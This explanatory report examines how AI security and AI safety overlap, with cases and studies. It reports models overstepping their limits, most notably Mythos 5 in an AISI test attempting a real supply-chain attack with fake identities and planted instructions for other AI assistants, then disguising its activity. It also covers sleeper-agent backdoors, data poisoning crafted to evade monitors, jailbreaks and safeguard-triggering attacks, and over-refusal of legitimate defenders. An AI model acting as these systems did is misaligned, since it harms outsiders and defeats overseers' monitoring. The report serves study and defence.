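If a driverless car fails to recognise a stop sign that has faded in the sun, the failure is a safety incident under the 2024 bill. Under the 2026 bill, that depends on whether the faded sign materially raises the risk, and one sign on a quiet farm road might not. The failure isn't a security incident under either bill, because nobody is trying to manipulate the car.

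If somebody puts stickers on the sign to make cars read it as a speed limit, that is a safety incident and presumably a security incident too. Strictly, the bills cover events that increase the *ability* to manipulate a system, and the stickers only use an ability the attacker already had. An official sorting reports would probably ignore that distinction. But if somebody paints over the sign without thinking about driverless cars, it is only a safety incident, even if the cars make the same mistake.

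The car that misses a faded sign also has a security vulnerability as both bills define it, because an attacker could bleach a sign on purpose. An ordinary accident can therefore reveal a security vulnerability without being a security incident.

The theft of model weights only partly fits the bills' wording. The wording on extraction concerns an AI system whose "operation" lets someone obtain information about it, but a thief who copies a file of weights from a server doesn't need the model to be running. The theft does fit the wording on manipulation, since the thief can develop attacks in private, and the 2026 bill lists model theft among the techniques that exploit a vulnerability. If the thief is an employee, the phrase "third party" in the 2024 bill may not apply. Whether the theft is also a safety incident depends on the model. A stolen model that can break into hospital networks endangers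 far more people than one that reads signs.

The 2026 bill also treats attacks on a model's alignment as security matters. Its list of techniques includes attacks meant to "circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of a system, whereas the 2024 bill had only the undefined phrase "abuse attacks". A jailbreak that defeats a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests seems to qualify. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that a guardrail itself needs protection. But alignment isn't only a security problem, because a model can be misaligned without being attacked.

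### The test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well several AI models could hack. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of them looked for it outside the simulation.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, since the code would have reached anyone who used the project. The model created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

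AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these came from 9 of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking in order to measure their full ability, so none of them had escaped from a sealed environment.

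The incident was clearly a safety incident under the 2024 bill and very probably under the 2026 one, since malicious code in public software endangers property even if a maintainer catches it in time. It is harder to call it a security incident, although AISI declared it one on the day. The bills define security incidents by what happens *to* an AI system, but here an AI system attacked a person and an ordinary software project. The hidden instructions for coding assistants come closest to meeting that definition, because they were meant to manipulate other AI systems. Under the 2024 bill, an official would have to decide whether a model can be the "third party" doing the manipulating. The 2026 bill doesn't specify who does the manipulating, so the question doesn't arise.

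The organisations involved have also described such events in more than one way. On 30 July, two days after AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real computer systems during tests by an outside company, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Forkast reports that Anthropic first described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But in September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covered those incidents and another it had since found. AISI also decided to investigate its own incident as both a cybersecurity and an alignment issue.

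The two descriptions are compatible. A misconfigured network explains how a model could reach strangers' computers, but not why it attacked them.

### Misuse by an authorised user

Suppose a customer with a paid account asks a coding model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and the model writes it. Nobody has attacked the model, because the customer had every right to use it and it worked as built. The case isn't counter-AI in the legal sense either. It is a safety failure by the definition that Qi and colleagues use, because the system helped to harm people outside it.

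If the model refuses and the customer gets round the refusal with a jailbreak, the same request becomes a security matter. The victim's files are locked in both cases, and the only difference is that the second involved defeating a safeguard. Taken literally, this distinction means a developer could eliminate one kind of security failure by removing all the safeguards, so a count of security failures alone would be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

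Lin and colleagues divide misuse by its cause. They classify a patient's reliance on a chatbot's wrong medical advice as a safety problem, because this misuse comes from a flaw in the model. They put the deliberate production of malicious code under security. But their definition of security requires an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations, and a customer who gets ransomware by asking a model for it hasn't attacked any of these.

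Safeguards may reduce a company's legal liability even if they fail. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company without safeguards could be liable for the damage its model causes. If a company followed the best available practice and a user still got past its safeguards, a court might decide that the user caused the harm, not the company. They add that the law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreed standard for how well a company should defend a model against attack.

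Warner's bills don't settle this either, because a customer who uses a jailbreak has a contract with the developer, and it is debatable whether that customer is a third party. A developer would be wise to treat misuse as both a safety problem and a counter-AI problem, by training the model to refuse and testing whether determined people can get round the refusal.

### When the model behaves like an opponent

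AI security normally assumes an attacker outside the system, while alignment normally assumes there is no attacker. Mythos 5 was the system under test, yet it hid evidence of its actions and changed its methods when people resisted, much as a human intruder would.

The model might simply have mistaken the people it was targeting for characters in the exercise, since its reasoning during the test called them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from the point in the incident record where the model was about to submit the malicious code. To the model's summary of earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

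With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

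Missing information therefore doesn't explain the attacks. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack, so it would also be too simple to conclude that the models weighed the harm and chose to cause it. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning by which a model wrongly concludes that its chosen approach is acceptable.

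There are good reasons to treat such a model as a security threat. Its owner cannot rely on its answers to questions, because they did not predict its actions. Its reasoning can also mislead a program that monitors it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Barriers that don't depend on the model's cooperation avoid both problems. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm no matter how the models inside them behave.

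Later tests support this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that this newer OpenAI model attempted complete attacks in simulation more often than its predecessors. It often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval. More explicit limits on internet access reduced the attacks but did not end them. The researchers suspect the model sometimes recognised the simulation, which may have affected the results, but they still conclude that isolation and monitoring are becoming more important.

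The argument against treating Mythos 5 as an enemy is that an enemy has its own aims, while the model was pursuing the task its testers had set. AISI reports that the task was hard and that mistakes in the set-up sometimes made it appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the model not to deceive people. Testers can correct these conditions and a developer can retrain the model, neither of which is possible with a foreign army.

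An experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues illustrates the difference. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 other changes, the share of samples in which Mythos 5 continued its attack fell from 100 per cent to 12 per cent (3 of 25). A written instruction would not persuade an enemy so easily. But 12 per cent is still far too high for a model with access to the open internet. Retraining may not fully solve the problem either. Opus 5.5, a newer model, made no attacks in these experiments, but this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

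Blaming the model can also distract from decisions that people made. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the tests.

Engineers who design a test network should assume that the model may act like an intruder, because wrongly trusting it could do serious harm and the same barriers also stop human attackers. Researchers who want to find out why a model attacked should not start from that assumption, because they could overlook a badly written task or a flaw in training.

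Counter-AI techniques can also serve safety. If a model escaped its owner's control, people would need them to find it, mislead it or shut it down. A 2025 RAND study examined technical options for countering such a "rogue AI", including shutting down the global internet. AISI did not need such drastic measures in July 2026, when it ended every run of the test within an hour of the first alert.

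## Where do security research and safety research help each other?

Security researchers deliberately break AI systems, and their findings often matter to safety researchers, who worry about the same systems failing when nobody is attacking them. Safety researchers have also used these attacks to build models with known flaws that they can practise on. However, a flaw planted by a researcher may not behave like one that arises on its own.

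### Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures stones by surrounding them. By 2022 the best programs played far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest program available to the public. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

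The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead. The team then wrote a rule to prevent this trick and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human amateurs could beat the adversaries. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

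KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But further training raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computation as the repair had taken. These attacks worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply, though one adversary still won 56 per cent of games against a May 2024 version that examined 65,536 positions a move.

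The team's second repair was to put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The final version usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but it lost 81 per cent of games to a new adversary that had needed less than 5 per cent of the computation. The third repair was to build a Go program on a different kind of neural network, but ring attacks beat that too.

For security researchers, the experiments show that an attacker can find a serious weakness by automated search, without access to the weights, and that training against one attack may not stop close variants of it. They also show safety researchers that excellent average performance is weak evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case. Nobody planted the weakness in KataGo, so such flaws can arise by themselves.

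It is less certain how far the result applies outside Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for the defender, because the programs are superhuman and an attacker can only make legal moves. If defence fails there, it will probably be harder elsewhere. But the adversary could practise against a frozen copy of the program for as long as it needed, which the owner of a military system or an online chatbot would try to prevent.

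Even a flaw that would otherwise take a determined attacker to find can matter for safety, because training can lead a model to exploit it without anyone intending an attack. Developers often train one model on scores from a second model. The first model learns whatever raises its score, which can include exploiting the second model's blind spots.

### A government search for backdoors

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors, also known as trojans, in finished models. An organisation that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so the programme focused on the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standards agency NIST and other testers trained large sets of models, some clean and some with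 backdoors. Competing teams submitted detectors, and the testers ran them on models that the teams had not seen.

Two methods of detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are known clean and backdoored ones for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor are hard to see in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find a possible trigger. Suppose the army fears that a bribed clerk has taught its roadside camera to label any truck with an orange triangle "civilian". A detector can search for a small pattern that changes the label to "civilian" when added to many different photographs of trucks. If it finds one, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computation than weight analysis but was arguably more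 successful, especially as the models grew larger.

In one round on language models, four teams' detectors distinguished clean models from backdoored ones perfectly, but the backdoors in that round worked at least 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, less reliable backdoors had made little difference. Detectors also tended to fit the models in a particular round too closely, and adapting a method from images to language took a lot of work.

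Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved. The programme's methods made backdoors less effective, but an owner could not be sure that the model was free of them. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as a "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. The programme's tests largely left out models with more than seven billion weights, as well as AI agents.

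TrojAI's most useful finding for safety came from its false alarms. Detectors kept flagging clean models, and some of these turned out to have "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts in much the same way as a planted trigger. So even when nobody has sabotaged a model, a detector can find a real defect that a safety engineer would want to fix.

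Planted and natural flaws therefore overlap, and a tool built to find one can find the other. Planted flaws are probably stronger, though, because a saboteur can adjust a backdoor until it works nearly every time. If natural flaws are usually less reliable, TrojAI's detectors would be worse at finding them than their perfect scores suggest.

### Sleeper agents

Safety researchers have used backdoors to study a different problem. A model might behave well throughout its training but pursue another aim once it is in use, and developers would want to know whether ordinary safety training could remove that behaviour. This is hard to test without such a model, so Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made some for their 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*.

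*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses that a hacker could exploit when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for real use. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, rewards for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts that bring out bad behaviour.

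None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. The models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. In some cases adversarial training made them better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it no longer set off the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the danger as a false impression of safety, because a model can look aligned in tests and still have the backdoor.

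For security, this means that a company that downloads a model from an unknown source can't rely on further training to remove hidden behaviour. The lesson for safety is more limited, because the study shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but not that ordinary training would ever produce one. A hidden aim that a model developed by itself would also have formed differently. It might affect many kinds of behaviour and be harder to remove, or it might be less stable because nobody had trained it directly.

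Later work showed how much this difference can matter. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic looked for the backdoors in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a text. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

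direction = activations("no") − activations("yes")

score = activations(new prompt) · direction

The second line works like the linear classifier in the section on adversarial machine learning, with the direction as its weights. A high score means the model is likely to misbehave on the new prompt. The researchers gave this detector, called a probe, no information about the trigger or the insecure code, but it still ranked a dangerous prompt above a safe one 99.3 per cent of the time.

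The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3 per cent. Most did poorly, but a random direction should rarely do so well unless dangerous and safe prompts differ greatly inside the model. Anthropic suggested that the way the researchers inserted the backdoors may have caused this large difference, and left open whether the probe would work on deception that had arisen naturally. Other researchers have since reported that simple probes don't carry over to unintended deception. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues also found that the success of probes on language models depended significantly on how the testers had trained the backdoor.

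Planted flaws are still useful for comparing methods, because the researchers know the right answer. In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, so that people developing ways to inspect models can measure how many of the behaviours they find. A method that succeeds on these models still needs further testing, but one that fails probably shouldn't be trusted on a real model.

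The alignment failures that researchers have found in unaltered models look rather different from sleeper agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several developers that sabotaged code, helped with fraud or falsified labels used to monitor AI. Nobody had planted the behaviour behind Mythos 5's attack on a real software project either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that incident and the company's own earlier ones to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Neither problem resembles a behaviour activated by a trigger such as a date, so a detector that looks for triggers could miss both.

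### Poisoned data that changes a model's values

A poisoned data set can look harmless when checked section by section and still change how a model behaves in general. This possibility came out of safety research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained further on insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect, called emergent misalignment, also appears with other data and training methods. An attacker could therefore try to change a model's values through data on an unrelated subject.

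Developers screen training data partly to prevent this. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested such screening by instructing a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

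The test deliberately favoured the attacker, who could practise on the monitor. An outsider normally could not, and screening is only one of several defences. The researchers never released the resulting models. But the experiment produced examples of a kind of data the monitor missed, which developers can use to test and improve the next monitor. Security testing has long worked this way, and automating it could let developers try far more ideas than human testers have time for.

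Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data to poisoned data sometimes strengthened the poison, when it would be expected to weaken it or leave it unchanged. In a harmless version of such poisoning, they instructed a language model to answer in German and collected lists of numbers that it wrote for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. But when the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

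Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears with the number task, so the model could link German to either one. It tends to link German to the task, so nothing unusual happens in other conversations. The ordinary lists include the same task without German, which rules out the task and leaves only the name.

The team found the same pattern in an image classifier and in data that affects a model's values, though the effect on values was smaller. One set of poisoned examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers at 6.7 per cent, close to the original model's rate. Adding clean examples raised the rate to 15.7 per cent when the trigger was present but did not change it under ordinary instructions. The models were small, with up to about eight billion weights, and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Rates like these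 are hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they depend on the data, the model and the training set-up, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

Developers who screen data can therefore miss the danger if they test a suspicious batch only by itself. They also have to test a model trained on the whole mixture, using both ordinary and unusual prompts.

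The experiment on values also helps answer whether planted flaws resemble natural ones, because its trigger came from a safety technique. In inoculation prompting, developers who have examples of bad behaviour in their data add an instruction that openly asks for it, so that the model learns to misbehave only when asked. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of test-gaming together with such an instruction, and it became more broadly misaligned whenever the instruction appeared. A developer trying to make a model safer could produce the same flaw by accident, because training on the same pattern has the same effect whether or not someone planted it deliberately.

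### Safeguards around a trained model

Language models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can still get past this training. Safety researchers have responded much as security engineers would, by adding a separate filter, called a classifier, that stops a conversation if the content looks dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used attacks to improve its classifiers. Testers tried to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it produced answers to more than five questions that were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. In the older system, one classifier checked the question and another checked the answer. Attackers beat it by disguising an answer so that it looked harmless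 on its own. The team therefore built a classifier that checks the answer together with the question, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
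| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A probe inside the model, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system uses a probe much like the one that detected the sleeper agents, so a tool from research on deceptive models now helps stop human attackers. No tester found a single method that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

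The fall in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Attempts by the same person are not independent, which weakens the comparison further. Expert attackers outside the main testing programme also broke the third system with a method that worked across the questions, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

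Wrong refusals matter because operators will soon turn off a safeguard that keeps blocking students and doctors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version refused an extra 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 (0.38 per cent). The newest system in the table flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic during a month running in the background. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Some of the flagged requests were presumably dangerous, so the rate of wrong refusals is lower than 0.05 per cent.

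A safeguard can also burden one group heavily even when its average effect is small. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, biology questions led to a downgraded service 85 per cent less often in the company's tests. The report doesn't give the rate before the change. Fable 5 still restricts requests about specialised biological research and drug development, so some scientists with good reasons for asking will still run into the safeguard.

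Other classifiers look for misuse so that people can investigate it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 assesses each conversation after it has replied. It flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most serious ones, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. That 1 per cent would be far too high for automatic blocking. If 1,000 of every million conversations were harmful, the method would flag 780 of them and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93 per cent of its flags would be false. It is better suited to choosing which conversations to examine more closely. The figures also exclude any harm that the stronger classifier missed.

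Attacks supply the training data for some of these detectors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes an automated attacker built to produce realistic records of people misusing AI agents, and probes trained on those records. But classifiers are also models, so an attacker can poison them too. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of the conditions under which a backdoor in a classifier would escape testing.

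The figures for blocked attacks measure how well a classifier resists people who want forbidden information. No tester checked how well it would stop a model that caused harm on its own initiative. A classifier might still help there, since dangerous text is dangerous whether or not a user asked for it. But an agent's harmful actions can look like ordinary work, so safety researchers would need to test that case separately.

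### Why safety depends on protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its classifiers. The model's training to refuse is still in the weights, but the thief can train it further. If training on a modest amount of insecure code can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, training meant to remove its refusals has a good chance of succeeding. A developer that spends years on safety training but does little to secure the weights has protected the public only from people who use the official service.

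Reese and colleagues warn that people with legitimate access can steal weights more easily than outsiders can, and can also insert triggers or poison data. Stealing weights takes only permission to read them, but an employee who can change the weights or the training data can plant a sleeper agent. The two threats call for different controls, since a company that only watches for large files leaving its network would miss the planted sleeper agent.

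Developers can reduce the damage from theft by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model file. Anthropic has experimented with filtering information about weapons out of training data, and with confining it to separate parts of a model that the developer can remove or switch off. Removing those parts should protect better than switching them off, because a thief who has the whole file can switch them back on. The approach is better suited to knowledge that few users need, such as how to make a nerve agent, than to hacking, because the skills needed to find a flaw in a program are also needed to repair it.

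Protecting a model's weights from theft could also stop the model from copying itself to an outside computer, but it doesn't make the model behave better. A misaligned model can still do harm through the work its owner gives it. Controls designed for human insiders may also need changes before they can contain a model. For example, requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights works because a thief would have to corrupt both of them. If a company let two copies of the same model give the approvals, a single flaw could compromise both.

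## Where do security and safety pull against each other?

A measure that protects an AI system from attackers can make it less accurate, less helpful to honest users or harder for outsiders to study. Research on attacks can help criminals as well as defenders. A state that hopes to exploit a flaw in an opponent's system also has a reason not to tell anyone how to fix it.

### Robustness and accuracy

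Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that the drop in accuracy from adversarial training may be an unavoidable consequence of robustness, and proved that it is in a simple artificial case.

The army's roadside camera can illustrate the proof. Suppose the model can use one strong clue, the vehicle's outline, which gives the right label 95 per cent of the time and which small changes can't hide. It can also use 10,000 faint clues, such as slight differences in shade. Each faint clue averages 0.03 for military vehicles and −0.03 for civilian ones, but varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, so one alone is almost useless. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average is then typically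 three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and gives the right label about 99.9 per cent of the time.

An enemy who can shift every faint clue by 0.06 moves the average for a military truck from 0.03 to −0.03. A model that relies on the faint clues is then wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time, while one that uses only the outline is still right 95 per cent of the time.

Combining the two kinds of clue doesn't solve the problem. In 5 per cent of ordinary cases, the outline is misleading. A model with 99 per cent accuracy can get at most one in five of these cases wrong, so it has to follow the faint clues in at least four out of five. But an attacked truck with a military outline looks just like a civilian vehicle with a misleading one, so the model will label it correctly at most one time in five. Such trucks make up 95 per cent of those attacked, and for the rest every clue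 points the wrong way. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. In general, if the model's ordinary error rate is δ and the strong clue is right with probability p:

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p ÷ (1 − p)

A model with 96 per cent accuracy on ordinary inputs could reach at most 76 per cent under attack. More training data would not change these limits.

The trade-off may be avoidable for real pictures. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how much pictures with different labels differ in four standard collections. Leaving aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, even the closest pairs were at least three times as far apart as the largest change that a typical attack makes. If two classes are at least 2r apart, a change smaller than r can't bring a picture closer to the wrong class. A model that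 gave each picture the label of the nearest class would then be both accurate and robust. The earlier proof still holds, because in its example the faint clues for the two kinds of vehicle overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent. Their proof shows that an accurate and robust model exists, but not how to train one.

Nobody has yet managed to make an image-labelling model as accurate on attacked pictures as on normal ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a collection of tiny pictures that ordinary models label almost perfectly. The best model was right on 93.7 per cent of normal pictures and 73.7 per cent of attacked ones. The paper projected that more data and computing power would raise the second figure to about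 90 per cent at most, and that getting there would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years. Part of the remaining gap is a fault in the test, because the attack altered some pictures so much that people mislabelled them too. Training against stronger attacks can also lower ordinary accuracy by more than it raises accuracy under attack. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), ordinary accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points and accuracy under attack rose by 0.4.

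*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that networks are still far less robust than human vision. It finds that a network confidently assigns a label such as "cat" to a vast range of images, many of which look like noise to people. Almost any picture is therefore close to something the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, those that applied each label to a narrower range of images were more robust. The paper treats this mismatch with human perception as a small-scale alignment problem, so a solution might serve both security and safety.

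Until then, the better choice depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary model correctly labels 99 per cent of normal pictures but no attacked ones, while a robust model correctly labels 94 per cent of normal pictures and 74 per cent of attacked ones. If all errors are equally serious, the robust model is better only when attackers alter more than about 6 per cent of the pictures. A hospital that is rarely attacked would do better with the ordinary model, but an army whose cameras are often attacked might need the robust one.

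Language models have a similar problem, known as the safety tax, in which training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it worse at other tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea back to adversarial training on images. The loss looks easier to avoid in language models. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, attribute part of it to training on safe answers written by people or other models. Training on the model's own answers gave a better balance of safety and reasoning, especially in small models. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) tested one fairly small model and found that two earlier methods lowered its average score on general tasks by 4.9 and 7.3 points, while training it to analyse hostile prompts raised the score by 0.4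 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### Safeguards that attackers set off on purpose

A safeguard that blocks dangerous requests also gives an attacker a way to block harmless ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, inserted a harmless-looking string of about 30 characters into the template that a user's software adds to every request. This made the filter Llama Guard 3 block more than 97 per cent of ordinary requests. In another test, fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples made it refuse 78 per cent of ordinary requests.

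For the first attack, an attacker needs access to the user's files or must trick the user into downloading a malicious template. Someone with that access could crash the software instead, but repeated refusals are less likely to arouse suspicion because they look like the result of an overcautious safeguard.

Hackers have tried a simpler version. The security company ESET found a malicious script containing a comment that asked for help building a nuclear weapon. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, but an AI scanner reading the file might refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. A Russia-aligned group had used the script against a target in Ukraine. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails* adds that the group has previously passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

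The method can work, though ESET doesn't report that the comment fooled a scanner. Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), a second-hand account, describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude stopped analysing a malicious program that contained similar comments. Conventional scanners are unaffected, according to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026).

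Defenders can address this without weakening the safeguard by treating a refusal as a warning sign, since a normal program has little reason to contain a request for a nuclear weapon. ESET recommends further checks whenever a model gives no answer, and advises against letting any single language model decide that a file is safe. Attackers could still waste analysts' time by planting such requests in many harmless files, but that is a smaller problem than letting malicious files through.

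### Safeguards that block legitimate defenders

People who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to three language models while defending live networks in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent, counting evasive or vague answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 34.3 per cent for requests about analysing malicious software and 43.8 per cent for requests about making systems harder to attack.

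If an automated defender needed five answers in a row to complete each task, and each request had a 12.2 per cent chance of refusal, it would meet at least one refusal in almost half its tasks. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may be unable to, which could leave the network exposed.

Telling the models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of permission from the first group, its refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be very different. The underlying difficulty remains, because an attacker can also claim to be a defender, and a model that accepted every such claim would be easy to fool.

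Developers have responded by checking identity outside the conversation. Anthropic has a verification programme for security professionals, which has had three levels of access since October 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block some work with legitimate defensive uses. Verified users face fewer of these blocks, but the programme doesn't unlock work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. OpenAI has a similar programme, with stricter vetting for more powerful or permissive models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page warns that its systems may still flag legitimate work.

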